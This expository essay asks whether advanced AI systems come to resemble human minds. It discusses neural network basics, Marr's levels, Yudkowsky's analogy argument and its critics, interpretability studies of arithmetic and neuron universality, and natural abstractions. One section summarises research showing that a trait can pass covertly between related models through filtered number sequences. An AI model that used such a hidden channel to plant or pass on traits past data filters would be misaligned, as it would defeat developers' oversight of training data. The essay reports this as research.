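# Will Advanced AI Think Like Humans? Convergence, Divergence and the Prospect of Connecting AI to Human Minds

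## What it means for a machine to think like a human

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They underlie nearly all of today's general-purpose AI, including the chatbots that write, translate and program. Their name comes from biology. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such devices could do simple calculations. Fifteen years later Frank Rosenblatt publicised the perceptron, a machine of artificial "neurons" that adjusted its own connections as it learned. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* gives this history and quotes the science historian Matthew Cobb, who calls the 1943 model "complete rubbish" as an account of real nervous systems.

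The name stuck anyway, and it suggests that brains and AI systems, both being neural networks, might work alike inside and that engineers might one day connect them. *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, compares this kind of reasoning to expecting every flying machine to flap its wings. "Alike" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

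### How an artificial neural network learns

A network consists of many small calculating elements, or units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is the curve. One common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Units are arranged in *layers*, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image network might learn to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. A network encodes a picture or a sentence as a pattern of numbers, called its *representation* of that input. The word also refers to the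 pattern of neural activity that the same picture produces in a brain.

Training adjusts the weights automatically, usually by *gradient descent*. For example, a unit might simply multiply its input by a weight of 0.2. If the input is 2 and the output should be 1, the unit gives 0.4, and the squared error is 0.36. The rate at which this error changes with the weight, found by calculus, is −2.4, so a slightly larger weight would give a smaller error. Training therefore raises the weight by a fraction of the size of that rate. If the fraction is a tenth, the weight rises to 0.44 and the output to 0.88. A large network adjusts billions of weights at once in this way, over many examples. *Backpropagation*, a method that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues brought to wide attention in 1986, makes this practical. It works backwards from the error at the output, layer by layer, to find how much each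 weight contributed.

In *imitation training*, the error is measured against data that people produced, such as text or expert chess moves, which the model has to predict. Language models begin this way. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and training adjusts the weights to make the writer's choice more likely. *Reinforcement learning* instead rewards outcomes, however the model reaches them. The reward may depend on which outputs people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, can depend on whether the answer is correct. Developers of leading models use imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards. Imitation pushes a model towards what a person would have written, whereas a reward for correct answers does so only where human ways of solving the problem are also the ones that work.

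The training target can affect a model's behaviour in odd ways. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because "30" appears more often in written text. People also miscount, but they would be unlikely to do so much more often at 29 than at 30.

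### Biological neurons and artificial units

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. A neuron receives chemical signals on its branches, called dendrites. If these signals excite it enough, it sends an electrical pulse down a long fibre, the axon, which releases chemicals onto the next cells. The artificial unit also adds up its inputs and applies a response curve, but it omits almost everything else. It has no equivalent of the brain's many types of neuron, or of neuromodulators, slower-acting chemicals that spread widely through the brain and change how whole circuits behave over seconds to minutes.

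The standard artificial unit also lacks dendrites. Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026), in *Local processors*, call it a "point neuron" because all its inputs meet at a single point. In pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, a dendrite can fire a local spike when several inputs arrive together, before anything reaches the cell body. A single branch of a human dendrite can compute "exclusive or", responding when one of two inputs is active but not when both are. An ordinary artificial unit cannot do this, because if each input alone pushes the total over a threshold, the two together push it further over. An artificial network needs an extra layer of units to get the same result.

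In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London trained networks to reproduce the input and output of a realistic computer model of one pyramidal neuron, millisecond by millisecond, and needed five to eight layers. This widely cited figure is probably a little high, since performance was already close to its ceiling at four layers, as *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out. Human neurons are harder to copy than rat neurons, according to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*. These results all concern simulated neurons, and living ones may be harder still. But the networks did reproduce the simulated neuron's behaviour, so as far as input and output go, the gap between a unit and a neuron looks like a matter of how many units are used. The simplicity of the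 units therefore does not by itself show that a large network must compute something different from a brain.

Artificial networks usually learn by backpropagation, which needs error signals to travel back through every layer along pathways that mirror the forward ones. Many neuroscientists consider this implausible in a brain. Hu and colleagues describe a possible substitute, in which feedback arriving at a neuron's upper dendrites acts as a local teaching signal. Models that work this way approximate backpropagation, so the two kinds of learning may be more alike than they look. But brains also grow and remove connections throughout life, while most artificial networks change only the weights of fixed connections.

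### Four levels of likeness

The problem of comparing minds made of different materials predates chatbots. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr argued that fully understanding any information-processing system requires three levels of explanation. The computational level describes what the system does and why that is the right thing to do. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level describes the physical machinery. Marr wrote that the levels "are coupled, but only loosely", and he used a supermarket cash register as an example. The register does addition, and the customs of shopping explain why addition is the right operation. For instance, buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order of the goods should not affect the bill. The machinery that does the addition can be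 gears or transistors.

For comparing AI with people it helps to cut things slightly differently, because researchers need different instruments to detect each kind of likeness.

| Level | Two systems are alike when | Nearest level in Marr's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | they give the same answers and make the same errors | Computational |
| Representation | they treat the same inputs as near to or far from each other | Algorithmic |
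| Algorithm | they go through the same steps | Algorithmic |
| Interface | signals can pass directly between them and be of use on arrival | No exact match; involves implementation and representation |

Linking behaviour to the computational level follows *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, but the pairing is only approximate. Behaviour, and errors in particular, can also be evidence about the algorithm, because different methods tend to fail in different ways under hard conditions. Marr learned this from his own work with Tomaso Poggio. They proposed two algorithms, in 1976 and 1979, for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Both rested on the same theory of the task, but experiments on human perception counted against the first and supported the second.

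Representation needs a more careful definition, because no unit in a network corresponds to any particular cell in a brain. Researchers therefore compare the relations between inputs. For example, *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) tests whether pictures that a network encodes similarly are also ones that evoke similar brain activity or that people judge to be similar. Suppose a network produces nearly the same numbers for a dog and a wolf but very different ones for a teapot, and a person's brain activity follows the same pattern. The network and the brain then match on those three pictures, regardless of what the individual units and cells do. *Representational similarity* is the degree of this match.

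Unlike the other senses of thinking like a human, interface does not require similarity. A thermostat and a boiler exchange signals without resembling each other in any important way. They need a physical channel and a code in which a signal from one has the right effect in the other. Similar representations might make such a code easier to find, but that hypothesis needs testing.

### The sum 36 + 59

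A child who has learned written addition adds 36 and 59 from the right. Six and nine make 15, so she writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, giving 95. A pocket calculator gives the same answer. According to Marr, calculators mostly work directly on decimal digits, so this one may use the same representation and carrying procedure as the child, although its hardware is entirely different.

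A general-purpose computer usually converts the numbers to binary, where 36 is 100100 and 59 is 111011. It can still add column by column and carry, so its steps are much like the child's, but it represents the numbers differently. The representation affects which numbers look similar. In decimal, 31 and 32 differ in only one digit, but in six-digit binary they are 011111 and 100000, which differ in every digit.

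Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, did this same sum. It used two parallel paths. One estimated that the answer was somewhere near 92, while the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. The model gave the same answer as the child and described the same method, but it used a different algorithm.

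The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. But other work also suggests that models don't add the way schools teach. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a helix, a curve that climbs as it turns. They propose that the models add by rotating along it, much as moving a clock's hour hand forward five hours from nine brings it to two. People adding in their heads may also estimate and check last digits, so the contrast is with the written method, not with all human arithmetic.

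Someone who saw only the answers could begin to tell the child from the model by the pattern of errors over many sums, but not by a single mistake. A child who forgets to carry answers 85 instead of 95, and a model whose estimate is off by ten might do the same. An answer of 94 would more strongly suggest the model, because an error in its last-digit path could produce that answer and a forgotten carry could not.

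None of these similarities would let the child's brain connect directly to the calculator. She uses it by pressing keys and reading the display. A wire from its adding circuit into her cortex would deliver voltages that her neurons could not use as numbers.

### Connecting a brain to a computer

A *brain-computer interface* is a device that connects the nervous system to a computer by recording neural activity, stimulating it, or both. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Brain-computer interfaces — Vocabulary* (2025), the international standard for the field's terms, describes it as a "direct communication link" between the central nervous system and an external system. In the standard's usage, one-way interfaces decode neural signals to control something external, such as a cursor or a robotic limb, while two-way interfaces also encode information as stimulation and deliver it to the nervous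 system. Invasive devices record through surgical implants, such as microelectrodes in the cortex, and non-invasive ones through sensors outside the skull, such as electrodes on the scalp. The definition does not require the computer to work like a brain. To move a cursor, software needs only a reliable mapping from neural activity to movement. Proposals to merge people with AI depend on something like passing an idea from an AI system's internal state into a person's, which is much harder.

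Two questions remain. The first is whether AI systems converge or diverge as they become more capable. *Convergence* means that the systems being compared grow more similar, and *divergence* means that they grow more different. A claim of either kind needs to specify the systems and the level of comparison, because a model could converge with people in its answers while diverging from them in the steps it takes to reach them. The second question is what the answer implies for connecting AI to human minds, whether through a learned translator, an implant, or ordinary language and teaching, and how much likeness each route would need.

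## The argument that a shared technique does not mean a shared inner structure

Researchers can measure, at least in part, whether AI systems come to resemble human minds, but the shared name can lead people to assume the resemblance without measuring it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against that kind of reasoning in 2008, several years before neural networks came to dominate AI. He was answering people who expected a big enough network to become intelligent because the brain is a big network. In 2025 he and Nate Soares restated the argument with a different target.

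### Birds, abacuses and earthworms

The 2008 version has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Two things that share one property need not share another.
2. Whether a thing works depends on its own mechanism, and not on its resemblance to something else that works.
3. What artificial networks have in common with brains is superficial.
4. The resemblance therefore gives no good reason to expect an artificial network to do what a brain does.

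The opening premise, that two things can share a property and still differ in their inner structure, is easy to accept. An alchemist who coats lead with yellow glaze makes it the colour of gold, but it is still lead.

Yudkowsky used an abacus to show that mechanism is what counts. Beads of solder on a circuit board look a little like an abacus's beads, and both devices can add, but the resemblance is not why the chip can add. The chip adds because its designers understood addition well enough to prove that transistors wired that way would perform it. It would still add if every abacus on Earth vanished. The Wright brothers did look at birds, but they knew their machine would fly because of a calculation that, Yudkowsky was fairly sure, did not include birds. Inventors who copied flapping wings had no such calculation, and their machines failed.

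The argument depends mainly on the claim that the resemblance is superficial. Yudkowsky wrote that artificial units resemble neurons about as much as a ball bearing resembles a foot, and that the two kinds of network share little beyond a web of connections. An earthworm's brain is also a web of neurons, so the web alone can't explain human intelligence. He suggested that brains might owe their abilities to the long pressure of natural selection rather than to their material. Brains are made of cells because evolution had cells to build with and could not start again with transistors.

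He also proposed testing arguments of this kind by asking how shocked one could reasonably be if the prediction failed. Astronomers who predicted Mercury's position from general relativity could reasonably be astonished if the planet turned up in the orbit of Mars. His contrasting example, published in November 2008, was someone who expected house prices to rise because they had not fallen for twenty years, and who would have no good reason to be astonished if they didn't rise.

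*The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways* applies the reasoning to inner workings. A neuron needs about a millisecond to recover after it fires, and someone who had only seen brains might conclude that any small computing element must need a similar recovery time. Transistors can switch about eight hundred million times faster. Unlike a transistor, a neuron has to be a living cell as well as a switch, so we can infer little about the limits of one from the limits of the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who knew how AI systems worked inside would find it as odd to expect human traits in them as to expect a robotic arm to bleed.

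The 2008 version is an argument against the conclusion that a network will be intelligent because brains are, while the 2025 version is against the conclusion that an intelligent network will work like a brain. Neither version discusses the further idea that a network could be joined to a brain, although the same reasoning applies. An aeroplane flies as a bird does but without flapping its wings, so a shared ability is not evidence of a shared method. Similarity does not make two things connectable either, since two human brains are about as similar as any two minds we know of, and people still have to talk to share their thoughts.

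If the argument succeeds, a shared name and a shared broad design are weak evidence that two systems have similar inner structures, though the structures may still be similar.

### Objections and replies

The economist Robin Hanson asked at the time whether Yudkowsky was saying anything more than "prefer better analogies". Hanson argued that the more fundamental the features two things share, the more likely they are to share others, and that it would be foolish to ignore this when predicting something new. The psychologist Dedre Gentner's work on analogy helps make the idea of fundamental features more specific by separating attributes, which belong to a single thing, from relations, which hold between things. Glazed lead shares an attribute with gold. Networks and brains may share relations: in both, experience strengthens some connections and weakens others, and these changes tend to improve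 later responses.

Yudkowsky conceded part of this. He wrote that results can carry over between two processes with closely matching internal structures, but that a single difference may make the inference fail. In his example, if one bit of a program's input is flipped, the new output may have nothing in common with the old one. The example fits ordinary programs better than trained networks, where a small change to a weight usually makes a small change to the output, a property that gradient descent depends on. The 2025 restatement includes a similar concession in a footnote, that we can learn something about aerodynamics from a bird and something about joints from a human arm. Both sides therefore accept that some facts carry over, but they disagree about which ones.

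Large networks did become capable, which is more awkward for Yudkowsky. In 2008 he wrote that expecting a neural network to think, unless it was as similar to human brains as those brains are to each other, was like building a computer in the form of a little person and hoping it would walk. Today's models succeed without being nearly that similar. He also doubted that people could get far by running advanced network algorithms on powerful computers without understanding how intelligence works. Critics reply that trial and error can succeed without the right theory, as it did when the Montgolfier brothers built a balloon that flew even though they wrongly thought smoke lifted it.

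Defenders answer that he was only arguing that sharing one feature with the brain was a bad reason to expect intelligence, whatever happened later. They add that the networks that succeeded needed other things besides connections, including a suitable architecture and a training task (predicting text) that rewards competence in many fields at once. This is a fair defense of the narrow claim. But his remark about the little person reads like a prediction, and the people who expected networks to work because brains are networks were right. Their success is some evidence that the resemblance went deeper than he allowed.

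On the question of inner likeness, though, the success of large networks helps his later argument more than it hurts it. He implied with his "unless" that a network would have to closely resemble a brain before it could think. Networks became capable without that close resemblance, much as aeroplanes flew without closely resembling birds, so their capability alone can't show that they work as brains do.

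In a podcast interview, Yudkowsky described the space of possible minds as very wide, with all of humanity in one tiny corner, like cars of the same make and model in different colours. Quintin Pope, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that the number of conceivable minds is the wrong thing to look at. Hardly any of the ways to colour a million pixels look like a photograph, and he expects that training can reach only a similarly small fraction of conceivable minds.

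Pope's main reason is that few learning methods work well. Evolution and AI researchers both arrived at systems that learn mostly by prediction, with a smaller amount of reward to steer them. Developers also train their models largely on text that people wrote, which narrows the possibilities further. Pope thinks the choice of method and data leaves little room for the resulting networks to differ. As evidence he cited stitching, in which researchers connect parts of separately trained networks, and an experiment that trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 numbers, each of which moved the weights along one direction. The experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers found those 40 directions by recording an ordinary training run of the same network. It shows that a single run changes the weights in few directions, but it doesn't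 show how close together two separate runs end up.

One commenter replied that minds could occupy a thin slice of the space of possible minds while humans occupy only a tiny corner of that slice. If minds vary in only 40 ways, and people differ in 3 of them and agree on the other 37, an AI system could still be very different from people in any of those 37. Pope answered that data shape a mind more than architecture does, so training on human data should bring a model close to people in the ways that matter for values and behaviour. That is a reason for optimism about imitation training, but less so about whatever reinforcement learning adds afterwards.

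*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises Yudkowsky and Soares's book for relying on vague theory, illustrated with lengthy parables and analogies. This criticism is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares because they warn against trusting analogies. Comparing birds with aeroplanes can show that two things may do the same work by different means. To find out how far this happens among neural networks, researchers can train several by the same method and examine their internal structure.

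### Reordering the hidden units

The idea that a shared technique produces a shared inner structure is most likely to hold for networks that have the same design and training data and differ only in their random starting values. If even these networks differ inside, the fact that two systems are both neural networks doesn't guarantee much similarity in their inner structure.

One difference between them is trivial and follows from arithmetic. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study networks with a single hidden layer, meaning a layer between the input and the output. The output is a sum with one term for each hidden unit:

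output = a₁·f(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂·f(w₂·x + b₂) + …

Each f(…) is one unit's output, calculated as before, and each a is that unit's outgoing weight. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Suppose one unit produces 3 and has an outgoing weight of 2, while another produces 5 and has an outgoing weight of 1. The sum is 6 + 5 = 11. If the two units swap places, along with all their weights, the sum is 5 + 6 = 11.

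A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the network's output, and layers in language models have thousands of units. Which unit learns which function depends on the random starting weights, so unit 7 in one network has no special relation to unit 7 in another.

Reordering units does not affect a comparison of representations, because it leaves the similarities between inputs unchanged. Other changes that preserve the output can alter those similarities. For example, some units use a common activation function that sets negative totals to zero. Multiplying everything that goes into such a unit by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten leaves the output unchanged but makes the unit's activity ten times as large, so it counts for much more when someone measures how close two inputs are. Copying a unit or adding units whose effects cancel out can also change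 the measured similarities.

Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units on "exclusive or" and found six distinct solutions in two families. The patterns of similarity in one family barely correlated with those in the other. They also showed that larger networks computing the same function can have nearly uncorrelated patterns, while networks computing different functions can have closely matching ones. Networks with more spare units have more of this freedom. Under certain conditions, always picking the solution with the smallest weights removes the freedom, and each feature's prominence then reflects how much it contributes to the output. A low similarity score can therefore come from how a network lays out its computation, and a high one from features that contribute nothing to the output.

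### Adding hours on a clock

Differences of method matter more than differences of order, and they are easy to see in modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour dial, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this on a dial with 59 hours. Each number was given to the network as an arbitrary symbol that did not indicate its size or its neighbours, and many of the networks learned to arrange the numbers in a circle.

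One way to use the circle, which earlier researchers had found, is to add angles. Zhong and colleagues call this the *clock* algorithm. Measured from 12, nine o'clock is at 270° and five o'clock at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and two o'clock is at 60°. The network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it needs a rule from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

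Each hour has two coordinates, its distance towards 12 and its distance towards 3. Nine is (0, −1) and five is (−0.87, 0.5). The rule for the cosine gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the matching rule for the sine gives 0.87. The result, (0.5, 0.87), is two o'clock. The network therefore has to multiply one number's coordinates by the other's. It can do this with attention, the part of a transformer (the standard design for language models) that controls how much each item in the input draws on the others.

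The *pizza* algorithm averages the two positions instead of doing this multiplication. The average is (−0.43, −0.25), which is halfway between the centre of the dial and seven o'clock. Seven is half of 14, the ordinary sum of 9 and 5. Seven o'clock is at 210°, and doubling that gives 420°, which is two o'clock again. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ordinary units can compute absolute values easily. The averages that belong to each answer fall in a pair of opposite slices of the circle, which gives the algorithm its name.

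The two algorithms give different scores to a candidate answer c. With a, b and c written as angles on the circle, the scores are:

clock: cos(a + b − c)

pizza: |cos((a − b)/2)| · cos(a + b − c)

The extra factor is the length of the average. Nine and five are 120° apart, so the length is cos 60°, or 0.5, and the signal is half as strong. For opposite hours the length is zero. Three and nine should give twelve, and one and seven should give eight, but the average of each pair is the centre of the dial.

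A dial with 59 hours has no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite pairs are still a problem. The networks got round this by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle were closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a pizza network down to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. The network also had extra circles with steps twice as long. On a 12-hour dial with doubled steps, three and nine both land where six normally is, directly opposite their sum, 12. One and seven both land where two normally is, opposite their sum, eight. These extra circles contributed little to the finished network's predictions.

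Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the learned attention a network could use, from none to all, to see what determines which algorithm it learns. Networks with little attention mostly used the pizza method and networks with more used the clock, with a sharp switch in between. In wider networks, the switch occurred at a higher level of attention. All of these networks had learned the task perfectly from the same set of sums. Many other networks used no circle at all. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that mastered the task had circular arrangements, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers.

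Later work has weakened this as an example of different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract procedure. This procedure is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets a large problem about remainders be replaced with several small ones. On a 12-hour dial, for example, the sum of 9 and 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4, and two o'clock is the only hour that does the same. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer to a set of numbers that are close together on that circle, and only one number belongs to all the sets. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours.

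Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and dispute that trained networks use the clock method at all. In the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, they examined the units that belong to a single circle, measuring the total input to each unit before the activation function. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these totals, and the points filled a disc, as the pizza method predicts, rather than lying on a ring, as the clock method predicts. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same result, and the two designs were almost indistinguishable. Another design, which kept the two input numbers separate, produced a doughnut-shaped surface that becomes the disc when flattened in the right direction.

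If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the best-known case of two algorithms for one task was mostly a difference in how the networks were described. But their result covers only modular addition, and the theorem behind it assumes that each unit's response rises and falls in a regular wave. That assumption may not hold for the many networks in which Zhong and colleagues found no circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) still treats the circle as a robust pattern across studies of this task.

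Part of the disagreement is about how detailed a description should be. These networks all narrow down the answer with several circles, but their units trace out discs in some networks and doughnuts in others. The coarser description may be enough for someone who wants to know what method a system uses, but connecting a wire to the system requires the finer one.

### Language models with different random starts

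Language has no neat geometry that training is bound to find, so separately trained language models can differ more. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five models with the same design (OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019) and the same training data but different random starting weights. They chose this set-up to make similarity as likely as possible. They ran 100 million tokens of text through all five models. For each neuron, or hidden unit, in one model, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activity rose and fell most closely with it. They then repeated the search after randomly mixing each layer's neurons together, which gave them a baseline. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation with its matches exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

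In the medium-sized version, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the threshold, compared with 4.16% in the small version. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, and more neurons would pass a lower one. But two language models built and trained the same way still have mostly different individual neurons.

The neurons that do recur tend to have large weights and to be inactive most of the time, but respond strongly when they activate. Many have an obvious function. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another makes the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that such neurons appear early and that over 80% of them are still universal at the next checkpoint. Although they are a small share of all neurons, switching them off made the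 models' predictions significantly worse.

Larger structures look more alike across training runs. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how a language model's internal structure develops during training, and compares four runs with different seeds (the numbers that set the random start). The overall layout was very similar in all four. The clearest difference was in a fin-shaped region associated with spacing, which did not go through the same stages in every run.

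*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models have more neurons in common, but that these make up a smaller share of the total. The study compared models from different families, with different designs and training data, including language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. It counted pairs of neurons across models that were each other's closest match. The number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With ten times as many neurons, two models have three to five times as many matches, and the matched share falls to between a third and a half of what it was. Untrained networks did not show this pattern, so it is not an artefact of having more neurons to search. Whether this counts as convergence depends on whether one measures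 the number of shared neurons or the proportion.

Dravid and colleagues offer an explanation. A network has more features to represent than neurons. The most useful features each get a neuron almost to themselves, and those neurons match because much the same features are useful in separately trained networks. Less useful features share neurons, and each network combines them differently. As models grow, more features get their own neurons, but the number of shared neurons grows faster. If this is correct, two models could encode much of the same information even if almost none of their neurons correspond.

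Researchers have tried to undo the mixing with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activity as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several on the same layer of the same model with the same data, changing only the autoencoders' random seed. When they used about 131,000 features for Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The language model was the same each time, so the differences came from the autoencoders used to describe it. The result therefore doesn't show that networks differ inside, though it is sometimes taken to. A mismatch between the feature lists of two models, or of a model and a brain, could arise in the same way.

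### The same picture from different insides

Gradient descent trained every network in the comparisons so far. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that produce the same output but whose weights were found in different ways. They started with small networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Each network draws one picture by taking the position of each point and returning its colour. They then used gradient descent to train new networks to draw the same pictures.

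The two networks produce nearly identical pictures but have different internal structures. In the evolved network that draws a skull, changing a single connection can open or close the mouth without altering the rest of the face. In the trained network, comparable changes distort the picture in ways that don't match any recognizable feature. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*, meaning that the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several unconnected pieces, and mixes together things that should be separate.

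These are tiny networks that each draw one picture, and Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models have the same fault. Even so, the result bears directly on the comparison with brains. Networks with matching outputs had different internal structures because they got their weights through different histories, and brains have a very different history from language models.

### Traits that pass only between related models

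Random starting weights have a lasting effect, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything that was not a number. They then trained a second copy of the original model on what remained. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the data did not mention animals.

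The transfer worked when teacher and student came from the same starting model, and generally failed when they did not. Numbers written by a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano did not transfer the trait to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. If the numbers had contained the trait in a form that any model could decode, changing the student should have mattered much less.

Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. When teacher and student begin with the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. Roughly, the change that made the teacher prefer owls also slightly altered the numbers it wrote. A student with the same starting weights can best reproduce those alterations by changing in a similar way, so it acquires the preference too. A student with different starting weights would reproduce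 them through some unrelated change.

This channel between two networks bypasses the meaning of what passes through it, which makes it closer to a direct connection than to a conversation. But it generally worked only when both networks had been trained from the same starting weights, and it was not enough that both were neural networks or even language models. A human brain and an artificial network have no such shared starting point, so a link between them would have to be built some other way.

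## Reasons to expect capable minds to become alike

Two systems with different starting points could still end up alike if the problems they face have few good solutions and both systems find them. Yudkowsky's objection to reasoning from resemblance doesn't apply to this argument, which depends on those two conditions rather than on a shared name or design.

### Minsky's aliens

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected intelligent extraterrestrials to think in ways similar to ours, because every problem solver has to work with limited space, time and materials. He called his two reasons for expecting this similarity economics and sparseness. He therefore expected people to be able to converse with extraterrestrials, provided the extraterrestrials wanted to cooperate.

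The economics argument is that a mind can manage its resources only if it can represent objects, causes and goals. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features. A creature that stored whole scenes would never meet the same one twice, so it could never learn from experience. Dividing scenes into objects picks out the subsets that recur.

The sparseness argument is that very simple ideas are rare, so anyone who searches through the simplest ones will find the same few. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow tried this with the first few thousand Turing machines, abstract computers that each follow a short list of rules. Some machines just stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. A machine that counted in a different way would be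 far more complicated, and Minsky thought it unlikely that any brain would find it first.

Arithmetic also can't be changed just a little. If 139 and 145 were the same number, 6 would be zero and 4 plus 5 would be 3, and nobody could use such a system to keep track of real things.

Minsky called his own arguments "very weak". He thought they might apply only to early stages of mental evolution, and that sparseness must fail for complicated ideas, which can vary in many ways. His experiment also worked upwards from the simplest machines. Gradient descent starts with a large network and adjusts all the weights together, so the argument carries over only if training favours simple solutions for some other reason. Minds can also share an idea but use different methods, as the child and Claude 3.5 Haiku do when they add 36 and 59. Sparseness is therefore a much stronger reason to expect agreement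 at Marr's computational level than at the level of the algorithm.

### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a more general version, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. *Natural Abstractions*, a review and critique of his work, summarises it as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. The hypothesis rests on the idea that most details of a physical system don't affect things further away. To predict what a gear will do to the rest of a gearbox, one needs to know its angle of rotation, not the jiggling of its atoms.

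Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give exact conditions under which one agent's concept must be translatable into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable, Λ, is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂.
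- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two distant portions of the gas, either one is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can always work out her variable from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. Bob's variable must also satisfy mediation, so it captures everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice's natural variable is something they have in common, so Bob's must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, so to be sure of working hers out, Alice must be able to recover it from either one, which is the redundancy condition.

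The theorem assumes that the two agents already agree in their predictions and in how they divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Natural variables don't always exist, and the interesting ones are usually only approximate. Being able to translate between two minds also doesn't make them alike, since a translator could extract Alice's concept from a mind that doesn't think with it. For example, if Bob's variable is the full state of every molecule in one portion of gas, the temperature can be calculated from it, but Bob may never have calculated it.

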